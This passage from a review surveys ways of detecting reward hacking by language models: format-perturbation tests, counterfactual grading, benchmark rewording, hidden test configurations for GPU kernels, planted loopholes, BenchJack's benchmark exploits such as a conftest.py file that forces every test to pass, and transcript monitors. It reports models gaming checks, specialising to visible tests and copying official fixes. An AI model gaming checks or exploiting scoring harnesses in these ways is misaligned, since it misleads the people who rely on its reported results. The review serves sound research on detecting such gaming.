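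Setting negative sensitivities to zero before dividing would fix both mistakes. A minimum size for Δ(format) would also stop EST from flagging trivial differences.

### A guarantee with a missing condition

Akter and colleagues offer a theorem that connects G to the gap between the proxy score J and true quality H. It assumes that a valid rewrite T changes true quality by at most δ, and that the audit misclassifies at most a share β of rewrites. If G exceeds the threshold τ, the theorem states that

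E[J(y) − H(y)] ≥ (τ / (1 − τ)) · Δ(content) − δ − β·M,

where E is the expected value and M is the largest change in score that any rewrite causes. At a threshold of 0.6, the factor in front of Δ(content) is 1.5. Akter and colleagues put δ at 0.15 or less.

The proof begins by rearranging G > τ into

Δ(format) > (τ / (1 − τ)) · Δ(content),

which is valid if the denominator of G is positive. Since the rewrite changes H by at most δ,

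J(y) − H(y) ≥ J(y) − H(T(y)) − δ.

Adding and subtracting J(T(y)) turns the right-hand side into

[J(y) − J(T(y))] + [J(T(y)) − H(T(y))] − δ.

The term J(y) − J(T(y)) averages to Δ(format), as the theorem requires. But the final step also drops J(T(y)) − H(T(y)), the gap between score and quality for the reformatted text. Dropping it is valid only if the judge does not underrate the reformatted text, which Akter and colleagues do not assume.

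Without that condition, the theorem is false. Take scores from 0 to 1 and an answer with J = H = 0.80, so that the judge is exactly right. The format variants and the paraphrases are just as good as the answer. But the judge penalizes plain prose and gives the format variants 0.50 on average, and it gives the paraphrases 0.65. Then Δ(format) is 0.30, Δ(content) is 0.15 and G is 0.67, so EST flags the answer. Even with δ at 0.15 and an error-free audit, the theorem implies that the judge overrates the answer by at least 1.5 × 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.075, when it does not overrate it at all.

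A weaker result does hold. From the first assumption alone,

[J(y) − H(y)] − [J(T(y)) − H(T(y))] ≥ J(y) − J(T(y)) − δ.

If a score falls by more than δ when the format changes, the judge must be treating the two versions unequally. It may be overrating the formatted version, underrating the plain one, or both. We need some measurement of H to tell which.

The theorem has little practical use even where the missing condition holds. If Δ(content) is zero, the bound is −δ or lower, so the judge could still be exactly right. If Δ(content) is negative, the bound is lower still. For the repetitive answer with sensitivities of +0.31 and −0.12, the bound is 1.5 × (−0.12) − 0.15 = −0.33, although people rated that answer about three points out of ten lower than the judge did. The bound is strongest when a judge reacts strongly to paraphrasing, which a good judge should not do.

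### Results with language models

To test whether EST works in practice, Akter and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on four tasks: summarising, following instructions, responding safely to risky requests, and answering questions at length with citations. They used either *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a policy learns from a reward model's scores, or *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. The judge was either GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B. Combining the tasks, model sizes, training methods and judges gave 32 conditions, each with ten checkpoints.

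Three people labelled 1,200 pairs of responses, 300 for each task, and their labels agreed well. The share of gaming ranged from 14% to 22% depending on the condition. It was highest for safety, which Akter and colleagues attribute to hedging that scores well without making an answer safer. In their breakdown by task and judge, training against GPT-4 led to 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more gaming than training against Llama.

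Most of the results are for a system that combines EST with two other detectors: a tracker that compares the judge's scores with human scores during training, and a detector for answers that become more accurate while their reasoning gets worse. The three together had a precision of 71.7%, a recall of 75.2% and an F1 of 0.734. For format exploits, Akter and colleagues report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 72.1% for EST. EST caught only 12% to 18% of exploits that did not depend on format.

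| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.534 |
| Bullets and headers | 0.565 |
| Disagreement between reward models | 0.687 |
| System without EST | 0.694 |
| Judge with a prompt hardened against gaming | 0.700 |
| System with EST | 0.734 |
| System with EST and the hardened judge | 0.789 |

Looking only for bullets and headers works poorly, as one would expect if many well-formatted answers are also good. EST improved the system's F1 by 0.04. The standard deviation between random seeds was about 0.03, so the improvement is probably real but not large. A better judge prompt alone achieved nearly as much as the whole system, and the two worked best together.

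A detector might work only with the rewrites that its developers had in mind. To check this, Akter and colleagues tried three new kinds of variant. They switched between formal and casual language, reordered sentences that did not depend on each other, and added or removed connecting words such as "however". With the threshold unchanged, F1 fell from 0.734 to 0.709. They consider this drop small, but the system reached 0.694 without EST, so the new variants kept only 0.015 of the 0.040 that EST had added. This is not surprising, since none of them removes bullet points or headers. Using the old and new variants together raised F1 to 0.748, so a wider range of rewrites seems to help.

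They also tried replacing the fixed threshold with the 90th percentile of recent values of G, which needs no labelled data and gave an F1 of 0.726. The disadvantage is that some outputs will always be in the top tenth, even in a training run with no gaming.

The system also worked on other model families. With thresholds set on the smaller Llama model, F1 was 0.741 for Mistral 7B and 0.727 for Qwen 2 7B. When Akter and colleagues calibrated the system on one judge and tested it on the other, F1 was 0.713 to 0.718. These models are old, and nobody has reported EST results for the current judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested.

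### Figures that do not fit together

The paper gives two overall F1 scores, 0.763 and 0.734. The abstract reports the higher one, with a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, but all three numbers are identical to those for a single condition, in which the smaller model learned to summarise through DPO with GPT-4 as the judge. The average F1 over all 32 conditions is 0.744, so 0.734 is more believable as the overall result.

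The thresholds are also inconsistent. A precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2% appear with a threshold of 0.6 in one place and 0.5 in another. In the second version, recall rises to 78.6% as the threshold increases from 0.5 to 0.6. That cannot happen on the same outputs, because a higher threshold can only remove flags.

To show that EST does more than measure length, Akter and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.734 for EST and 0.534 for length alone. These are also the F1 values they report for the full system and for length. AUROC and F1 measure different things, so two matches to three decimal places are very unlikely to be coincidental. The AUROC column probably contains F1 values by mistake, which would leave EST without a known AUROC. The paper also gives two different values for the correlation between G and length, 0.18 and 0.08.

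If the 1,200 labelled pairs were spread evenly, each condition had about 37, of which only six or seven were gaming, so small differences between conditions mean little.

None of this shows that EST fails. The comparison of the system with and without EST is the best evidence that it helps, and the results are consistent across the paper. But a reader should treat the third decimal place as meaningless and the abstract's figures as slightly too high.

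### The version for reinforcement learning

Akter and colleagues also describe EST for agents that learn to play games or control simulated robots. Here J is the reward function and H is whether the agent really did the task. Instead of layout, the tester changes things the agent might be exploiting, such as friction in a simulator, the boundaries of the world or noise in the observations. If a small change in the physics eliminates a robot's high reward, the robot was probably relying on a flaw in the simulation. The equivalent of a content variant changes features that matter for the goal.

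The 2026 paper reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. However, an earlier version of the study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the same figures, including those for each type of exploit, and has no perturbation test. Its results come from six other detectors, which look for signs such as unusual sequences of actions or impossible scores. The 2026 paper describes the same six. The figures are therefore evidence for those detectors, not for EST, and do not show that perturbation tests work in reinforcement learning.

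### Paired probes for a reward model

EST needs outputs from a policy, but a tester can also look for format bias before training begins. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library that includes such a test for reward models. The tester writes pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, such as a neutral version in plain prose and a biased version with headers and bullets. The reward model scores both, and the library subtracts the neutral score from the biased one. It then divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. The result, Cohen's d, is positive if the reward model favours the biased version.

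This design avoids some of EST's difficulties because it doesn't rely on a ratio that can go wrong, and a person can check each pair. A full scan of an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about five minutes on one A100 GPU. But like an audit of a judge, this design doesn't show which biases a policy will exploit.

Nadaf tested two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Formatting had an effect of −0.95 on Skywork and +0.91 on ArmoRM, so the same bullet points would lower the score from Skywork and raise it from ArmoRM. Confidence also had opposite effects (−2.08 and +2.40). If these results hold up, a developer could not assume that an exploit found with one reward model works on another.

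These results rest on only two pairs for each bias, and only one for repetition. With two pairs, formatting effects of this size could easily be chance. The single repetition pair left no spread to divide by, so that result came out as infinite. Nadaf calls that value an artefact and recommends at least 30 pairs for each bias, with confidence intervals. The method is sound, but these results are better read as a demonstration of it than as findings.

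### Grading against a false answer

For questions that have a reference answer, a tester can also keep the answer being judged the same and change the reference. A correct answer should pass when the judge has the true reference and fail when the judge has a false one. If it passes both times, the judge is not comparing it with the reference.

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to detect *blind attacks*, which are answers for which the judge's verdict does not depend on the true answer. The judge grades each submission twice, first with the true reference and then with an irrelevant one such as "Penguin". An answer that passes only with the true reference counts as correct, one that passes with both as an attack, and one that fails with the true reference as wrong.

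For example, one question asks which city held the 2002 Winter Olympics. The reference is Salt Lake City, and "Denver" is an honest mistake. The attack rewords the question as "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?" This contains no answer, but some judges accept it. If they also accept it when the reference is "Penguin", the detector flags it.

Liu and colleagues took 100 questions from each of six datasets and gave seven judges a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack for each question.

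| Judge | Attacks accepted with one grading | Attacks accepted with two gradings | Correct answers flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 12B | 80.2% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7% | 44.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.8% | 21.2% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2% | 5.5% | 62.5% |

The second grading removed nearly all successful attacks on the three strongest judges while causing few correct answers to be rejected. It worked less well with weaker judges, which followed the instructions less consistently. Llama 3.1 8B flagged most of the correct answers, so its low rate of accepted attacks is weak evidence that it could detect them.

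The prompts make these results look better than they should. The first prompt instructed the judge to accept an input that "aligns with the question", which nearly invites the attack. The second instructed it to accept such an input "even if rephrased or paraphrased". A judge that follows instructions well will therefore accept a reworded question both times, as o1 almost always did. The experiment shows that the decision rule works when a judge behaves this way, but not how often the rule would catch an attack that the prompt does not describe.

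The rule should also apply to the worthless answers in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, such as a lone "{", since these cannot depend on the reference. But those judges accepted such answers only some of the time. If a judge accepts one in 61% of gradings, independently each time, the second grading would catch only 61% of the attacks that passed the first. Using three false references, and flagging the answer if the judge accepts it for any of them, would raise this to 94%. Liu and colleagues also suggest using several false references, but they would combine the verdicts into a consensus to avoid false alarms, which would catch fewer of these answers.

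The detector would also wrongly flag a correct answer if the judge ignored the false reference and relied on its own knowledge, because the answer would then pass both times. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges after replacing the references with wrong answers. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

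GPT-4o's drop is less worrying for this detector than it looks. The judges in Lee and colleagues' study did worst when they had to accept an answer that matched the false reference. This rarely matters here, because almost nobody will answer "Penguin". The detector needs the judge to reject true answers when the reference is false, and GPT-4o failed to do so for only about 3% of the correct answers in Liu and colleagues' test.

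Regrading against a false reference doesn't require rewriting the answer, so it avoids EST's problems with imperfect variants. But it cannot detect a layout bonus given to a correct answer, because that answer still fails against the false reference. It also cannot be used on open-ended work such as an essay or a chat reply, which has no single reference to replace.

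## Changing or withholding the test items of a benchmark

Bullet points don't raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test, but the model can still pick the right option for the wrong reason. For example, it may have memorised the wording of the question, or the correct option may look different from the others. An evaluator can check for this by changing the test items rather than the model's answers.

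### Rewording the questions

*Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) presents C-BOD (Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector). One language model rewords every question in a benchmark but leaves the answer options unchanged, and the model under test answers both the original and the reworded questions. A model that understands the questions should do about equally well on both.

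Some answers will change by chance, so C-BOD applies McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions where the result changed. If the model gets b questions right only in the original wording and c right only in the new wording, then

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

If wording made no difference, a χ² value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right only in the original wording and 35 right only in the new one. Then χ² is (60 − 35)² / (60 + 35) ≈ 6.6, which is above the threshold, so C-BOD reports overfitting.

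Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested models on reworded questions from MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. On rewordings by Claude 3.5 Haiku, 22 of 27 open models did significantly worse, and the average loss across all 27 was 2.15% of the original score. The abstract's figure of 2.75% averages only the models with a significant loss. GPT-5-mini fell from 90.56% to 88.35%.

These losses are small enough that bad rewordings could explain much of them. An o3-based check found errors in 1% to 2% of the rewordings, which the researchers corrected, but it may have missed others. In one of the six published examples, the original question divides 7 by the reciprocal of a number, but the rewording divides 7 by the number itself. The researchers attribute the model's failure to overfitting, even though the equation changed. The results table also has errors. One row shows a model's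 accuracy rising from 68.71% to 68.77% but reports a loss of 3.2%.

More accurate models lost more points when questions were reworded, which Cohen-Inger and colleagues interpret as a sign of deeper dependence on the wording. The pattern could also arise because weak models owe more of their points to guessing, which earns the same score on average after rewording. Rewording new questions that no model could have memorised would be a useful control. If scores fell by 2% there too, the rewording itself would explain the drop.

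Rewording a benchmark's questions can also fail to expose a model that has learned them in several wordings. According to Arena, which ranks chatbots, a model with only 13 billion parameters scored 85.9 on MMLU in 2023 after training on rephrased test questions.

### Reordering the options

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of MMLU and moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn. When the prompt contained five solved examples and asked for an immediate answer, the small model Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. When the prompt had no examples and asked the model to think step by step, the gap between its best and worst positions was only 5.1 points. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 2.2 to 8.1 points in English, depending on the prompt, but reached 20.8 points in Chinese. Models that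 reason at length before answering were almost unaffected.

Other results on option order are mixed. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), reordering the answer options usually changed scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by more than 5 points. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that Grok 4's score on one small medical benchmark varied more when the options were reordered than when the model repeated the same test. But in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options in law-school admission tests changed the outcome on only 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for leading models. For small models, it changed the outcome on 25% to 30% of questions, but about as many answers became right as became wrong, so average scores hardly changed.

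A very high score can hide a position bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a finding by Tamba that the bias is detectable only when a model's accuracy is between about 60% and 95%. GPT-5 answered 98.7% of the questions correctly on one official LSAT, which left almost no room for reordering the answer options to change its score.

A preference for one position raises a score only if the correct answers cluster there. MMLU spreads them evenly, so a model that always chooses D when unsure gains nothing on average. On an unbalanced test, the same habit could raise the score substantially. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given only the answer options for 400 legal questions. It chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 7.7%, so its accuracy was 65.0% when the correct answer came last and 12.2% when it came first. Shuffling the options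 removes this advantage, but it doesn't help if the correct option is recognisable in any position.

### Removing the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how recognisable correct options are by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose an answer from the options alone and testing it on items it had not seen in training.

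| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options. A small model scored 41% on MMLU-Pro. If it recognises a share s of the correct answers and guesses the rest, then s + (1 − s)/10 = 0.41, which gives s ≈ 34%. The same calculation for MMLU, with four options, gives about 19%. The extra options seem to have made the correct answer easier to recognise, although they should have made guessing harder.

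GoldenSwag is an attempt to repair HellaSwag, a benchmark on which models did well without seeing the questions. Without the questions, untrained models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Even if one model does poorly when shown only a benchmark's answer options, those options can still contain clues that another model can learn.

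Such clues do not necessarily raise a model's score. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that could exploit the clues may still answer properly when it has the question. Choosing correctly from the options alone may also require some knowledge of the subject. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options, with no fine-tuning. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers, from three other models. The models often tried to guess the missing question. Their guesses matched the real question in 83% of cases when they answered correctly and 9% when they answered wrongly.

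Some of the traces did show a shortcut. One item asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option that does not belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues removed this clue by replacing the engine with a gas stove, making the options more alike, the model chose the glass bottle. Models differ in which items they can solve this way, so *BenchMarker* (2026) uses a majority vote of three models to look for flawed items.

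Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The model writes its own answer, and a second model judges whether it matches the reference. On maths problems, this method's agreement with a rule-based check was 0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while multiple choice scored 0.26. But a policy can learn to fool the judging model. Huang and colleagues' policy fooled its judge with single-symbol replies, even though the judge had the reference answer.

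### A configuration that the search never sees

All of these tests examine a finished model. A developer who keeps improving a system against a score can instead withhold part of the test until the end, as *EvilGenie* does with some of its test cases. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied what happens when language models improve programs this way.

The programs were *kernels*, which run in many parallel copies on a graphics processor (GPU). Ten tasks came from scientific computing, such as simulating heat flow, and twelve from cryptography. Each task had one hidden *configuration* and several visible ones, usually three. A configuration is a setting that the program must handle, such as the size of a grid.

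Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each started from a simple working program. In every round, the model received the task description, the best program so far and the latest test results, and wrote a new version. A test program checked the new version's output and measured its speed on each visible configuration. The score was the geometric mean of these speeds, each expressed as a fraction of what the hardware could sustain. Any wrong output reduced the score to zero. The new version replaced the best program only if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the best program on the hidden configuration for the first time.

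The instructions required code that would work for any configuration, and nobody asked the models to game the test. Of 65 runs, 53 improved the visible score by at least 5%. In 16 of those 53, or 30%, the gain did not transfer to the hidden configuration. Ten of these programs were slower there than the starting program, four were about as fast, and two gave wrong results. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 20% to 44%.

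### Four ways to fail

Gallego sorts the failures into four modes. Speeds in the table are relative to the starting program, so 1× means no change.

| Failure mode | Programs | Example | Visible speed | Hidden speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fast code only for the visible configurations | 9 | Opus 4.7 on sumcheck | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| B. Wrong code on a path that the search never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro on LogUp | 36.5× | Wrong output |
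| C. Special code for a hidden configuration that the task description revealed | 4 | GPT-5.5 on Kyber | 3.92× | 4.08× |
| D. A strategy that suits only the visible data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro on bucket scatter | 6.87× | 1.02× |

Sumcheck, the first example, is part of a cryptographic proof and multiplies values from d tables. Every visible configuration had d = 2, while the hidden one had d = 3. In outline, the winning program looked like this:

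```
read d
if d == 2:
    run a short, hand-tuned calculation
else:
    run a slow general loop
```

The search never timed the general loop, so the model was not rewarded for making it faster. The instructions banned fixing d in advance, but the program read d while running, as required, and then branched on it. Gallego concludes that such bans do not help, because a model can follow the wording and still specialise.

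In the LogUp task, Gemini wrote a second branch for the kind of arithmetic that the hidden configuration used, but one constant was off by 5 in about 9 billion. No visible configuration ran that branch, so the error had no effect during the search. GPT-5.5 got the same constant right, and its program was 27.2 times as fast as the starting program on the hidden configuration.

The bucket-scatter program, which had no special branch, assigned each bucket to one worker. This was efficient as long as the data filled the buckets evenly. In the hidden data, one bucket received about 38% of the traffic, so a single worker did much of the job while the others waited.

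The remaining two of the 16 failures were harmless. The programs were better, but on the hidden configuration the starting program already ran about as fast as the hardware allowed.

The 16 include no Mode C cases because all four Mode C programs passed the hidden test. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the hidden configuration, and the models had written code for it. The 30% therefore leaves out these four programs, and it also includes two harmless cases. Correcting for both gives 18 of 53, or 34%.

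Claude Fable 5 assigned these categories, which involve judgement, by a fixed set of rules. A second AI grader that did not see its decisions agreed on 15 of 21 cases. Gallego also repeated the sumcheck run with Opus. The new winning program had no branch on d, but its speed on the hidden configuration was again 0.89×, because the model had tuned the arithmetic for only one of two number systems. The hidden configuration changed both d and the number system, so an evaluator cannot tell from a slowdown which of the two the program had specialised in.

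### Removing the leak

To test whether the task descriptions had caused the mode C programs, Gallego reran all three models on the three affected tasks, both with descriptions that revealed the hidden configuration and with descriptions that did not.

Four of nine winning programs contained a branch for the hidden configuration when it was leaked, and those branches disappeared when the leak was removed. One other program had code for the hidden case, but its gain was real because GPT-5.5 had chosen that size, a standard one in cryptography, without being told and had tuned the code for every size.

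The effect on hidden performance is much less clear. On the Kyber task, GPT-5.5's hidden speed fell from 2.31× with the leak to 0.68× without it, a result Gallego emphasises, while Gemini's rose from 0.54× to 2.17× and Opus went from wrong output to 2.29×. Each combination had only one run, so chance differences between runs could explain all three changes. Overall, seven of nine programs passed the hidden test with the leak and eight of nine without it. The experiment gives good evidence that models use a leaked configuration, but little evidence of how much this inflates their results.

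### How feedback wears out a test

Gallego also proves a limit on how far an evaluator can trust a reused test. Suppose the evaluator draws N configurations at random and uses them in every round. A program written before the draw would probably have an average score on those configurations close to its true average. But if a model has revised the program using the scores, the program may suit those particular configurations, and its average score on them may not be close to its true average.

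The proof deals with this by counting what the model could have learned. If the model receives k bits of feedback in total, where a bit is one yes-or-no answer, it can have seen at most 2ᵏ different sequences of feedback. Each sequence leads to a particular program, so the evaluator can imagine a list of every program that the model might have written. The evaluator then needs a margin of error wide enough to cover the whole list at once. With probability 1 − β, the true score is at most r below the measured one, where

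r = B · √( ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

and B is the range of possible scores. More feedback widens the margin, and more configurations narrow it.

If the model learns only whether each new program beat the old one, it receives k = 10 bits over ten rounds. Certifying the result to within a tenth of the range, with a 5% chance of error, then requires about 530 configurations. Gallego's tasks used three, which gives a margin of 1.33 times the whole range and so provides no guarantee. The models actually received three precise speeds in each round, or up to 1,920 bits over ten rounds, which would require about 67,000 configurations for the same tenth-of-the-range margin.

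Even without feedback, the formula requires about 184 configurations, because three random draws give a poor estimate of an average. The formula shows that the visible score comes with no useful guarantee. It does not predict how inflated that score will be, because it describes the worst case and Gallego chose the configurations by hand instead of drawing them at random.

A better analysis could not shrink the margin much in general. Gallego proves that if programs can recognise which configuration they are running on, one-bit comparisons are enough to inflate a score at nearly the rate the formula allows. A computer proof checker has verified these results, except for two classical inequalities that Gallego takes as given.

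### Choosing what to hide

Hiding a configuration helps little if a model can guess it. Standard cryptographic schemes use only a few moduli (numbers at which the arithmetic wraps around), so a program can include a branch for each, and a hidden modulus chosen from them tests whether the model knows the standards. If the evaluator instead picks an input size from 100,000 possibilities, a program with branches for a few sizes has almost no chance of including the right one, and Gallego proves that such branches gain very little.

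The sizes should also avoid obvious patterns. In two of the scientific tasks, hidden grids 192 and 1,536 cells wide exposed programs that the models had specialised for powers of two, such as 256 and 1,024.

This protection does not extend to programs that treat whole ranges of values differently, such as all sizes above 1,000. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, sorting them into ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as naming individual values. The protection also does not help with mode D, where the program relies on a property of the data and never identifies the configuration. For mode D, Gallego's evidence supports changing the data itself, as the bucket-scatter test did.

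### What a text search misses

Gallego recommends searching the code for branches that test configuration values, such as "if d == 2", before running any hidden test. The search is quick and finds every program in modes A and C that specialises through such a branch.

The search also flags legitimate code. On one hashing task, Opus wrote and tuned a separate branch for each of the three settings that the description allowed, and its program was 6% faster on the hidden configuration. Gallego does not report how many honest programs the search would flag, so its precision is unknown. A person still has to check whether the model tuned every branch with equal care.

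One of the worst slowdowns came from a program with no new branch. For a task that involved multiplying large binary numbers, Opus rewrote a shared multiplication routine to use a table of 16 entries. Each thread (one of the parallel copies of the program) has a limited number of registers, the fastest storage on the chip. The visible configurations needed three copies of the routine per thread, and the program ran at 2.10×. The hidden configuration needed fifteen, so the tables no longer fitted into the registers and spilled into slower memory, a problem known as *register pressure*, and the speed dropped to 0.34×.

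The text of that program doesn't refer to any configuration, and only a run on the hidden configuration revealed the problem. It is debatable whether this is an exploit or just an optimisation with a bad side effect, and the two AI graders put it in different modes.

That run also has to measure speed. Eight of the nine mode A programs gave correct output on the hidden configuration but were slower than the starting program, so a hidden test that checked only for correct output would have passed all eight.

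### Planting loopholes

Hidden tests show that a gain is not general, but someone still has to work out why. Planted loopholes like Efroni's remove that step, because a program records each use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* adds a mock file system with loopholes to 21 text games. The researchers tested 12 models in runs of three games and counted a run as a hack if the model used a loophole in any of the three.

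| Planted loophole | What counts as a hack | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | Opening it | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
| A bug in the game's code | Exploiting it | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | Opening it | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| A file that inserts text into the opponent's prompt | Writing to it | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

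The average over all four was 17.2%, but a model's rank depends heavily on the loophole. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs least often, in 8% of runs, but read its opponent's instructions in 34.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited bugs in 36% of runs and never read those instructions. If a benchmark had only one of these loopholes, the order of the two models would depend on which one it had. The figures for bugs are rough, since they come from only 25 runs per model.

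Automatic recording shows what an agent did, but people can still disagree about how to interpret it. An agent that opens every file to see what is there is counted as having hacked, even if it never uses the solution. The count for bugs is more convincing because an agent has to exploit the flaw to be counted.

The researchers also tried forbidding hacks in the prompt, which lowered the hacking rates of all five models they tested, but not to zero. In runs of ten Wordle games where the models remembered earlier games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. An evaluator who uses only single games may therefore underestimate how often an agent would cheat over a longer job.

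### Auditing the benchmark

Most benchmarks already have unintended loopholes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an AI system that looks for them before anyone tests a model. BenchJack directs a coding agent, Claude Code in the paper's experiments, through three stages. The agent first maps where the scoring program handles anything that a tested model controls. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers that the model can read, a scorer that shares the model's environment, or a judge that follows instructions hidden in the model's response. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official scoring process. The exploit may use only information and actions that a tested model would have.

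SWE-bench Verified can be exploited with one short file. The benchmark applies a model's changes to a piece of software and then runs the tests in the same container (an isolated workspace). It restores the original test files first but does not remove new files. PyTest, which runs the tests, automatically loads any file called conftest.py, so a nine-line file with that name can change the result of every test to a pass. Withholding some of the tests would not help if they ran in the same container, because the file would change their results too.

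Wang and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On nine of the ten, BenchJack's exploits achieved nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or all of them, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is. One flaw that affects every task, such as the conftest.py loophole, matters more than dozens that each affect only one.

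The audit shows what a model could do, which may be far more than models actually do. Still, at least one published score depended on a loophole. IQuest-Coder-V1's reported score on SWE-bench was 81.4%, but the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the code's history.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones when it ran again. Only four of the repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The others failed mainly because of basic design choices, such as running the model and the scorer in the same process, which a small repair cannot undo.

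On the four benchmarks with better designs, Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair three times. The share of tasks in which BenchJack found an exploit fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop computers. Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so a loophole that it tends to overlook could have survived every round.

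## Monitors that read transcripts and internal signals

BenchJack can find a loophole in a benchmark, but an evaluator still has to look at what a particular agent did to determine whether it used the loophole. Few teams can read thousands of long transcripts by hand, so many use a *monitor*, a model that reads a record of another system's behaviour and rates how likely it is that the system was gaming the evaluation.

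### From a record to a flag

A monitor's ability to detect exploitation depends first on the information it receives. The smallest useful record contains the task and the agent's final answer or program. A full transcript adds every command and its result, which can show that the agent opened an answer file or deleted a test. It may also include the agent's reasoning. Some monitors read no text and instead use the numbers a model computes internally.

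The evaluator also writes a prompt that defines gaming and asks for a verdict or a score, for example from 0 to 100. The definition matters because monitors can confuse gaming with honest failure and miss an exploit that no prompt mentions (Kezendirane, 2026, *Hacking or Just Failing?*).

The evaluator needs data to choose a threshold, because a score of 70 does not mean that 70% of runs with that score are exploits. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) collected successful runs from before the models had any training that rewarded cheating, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 2% of these runs. One benchmark had only 187 of them, so the threshold depended on the three or four with the highest scores, and the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 5%.

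### A case file and a vote

GSO is a benchmark in which models try to speed up real software. A model's patch (its changes to the code) succeeds if the software still passes its correctness tests and the speedup is at least 95% of what a human expert's patch achieved.

These tests can miss a bad patch. In one task, a function had to return selected rows from a dataset, which it could do much faster if the row numbers were consecutive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the function test for this by checking only the first, middle and last numbers. If a user asks for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, the three checked numbers are 0, 2 and 4, just as in a consecutive list, so the function returns row 3 instead of row 7. None of the benchmark's tests used such a list.

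Shetty and Jain (2025) built a monitor called HackDetector to find patches like this. For each patch, it assembles a case file with the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric that separates real improvement from gaming. GPT-5 then reads the file K times independently, each time giving a verdict and its reasons. The majority verdict becomes the label, with a confidence of

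max(h, K − h) / K,

where h is the number of readings that call the patch a hack. If four of five readings do, the patch gets the label "hack" with a confidence of 0.8.

The expert's patch is probably the most useful item in the file, because it shows what a real improvement looks like. Taking a majority vote over five readings mainly removes noise. If GPT-5 calls a patch a hack in 70% of readings, the majority will do so 84% of the time. But if it recognises an exploit in only 30% of readings, the majority will catch that exploit just 16% of the time. A confidence of 1.0 means that GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five readings, which can happen even when the answer is wrong.

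On average, HackDetector labelled 30% of each model's attempts as hacks. Exploits that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts. Shetty and Jain refined the system by checking hundreds of the hacks it had detected. These checks provide good evidence about false alarms but little about how many exploits the monitor missed.

### Three detectors on the same runs

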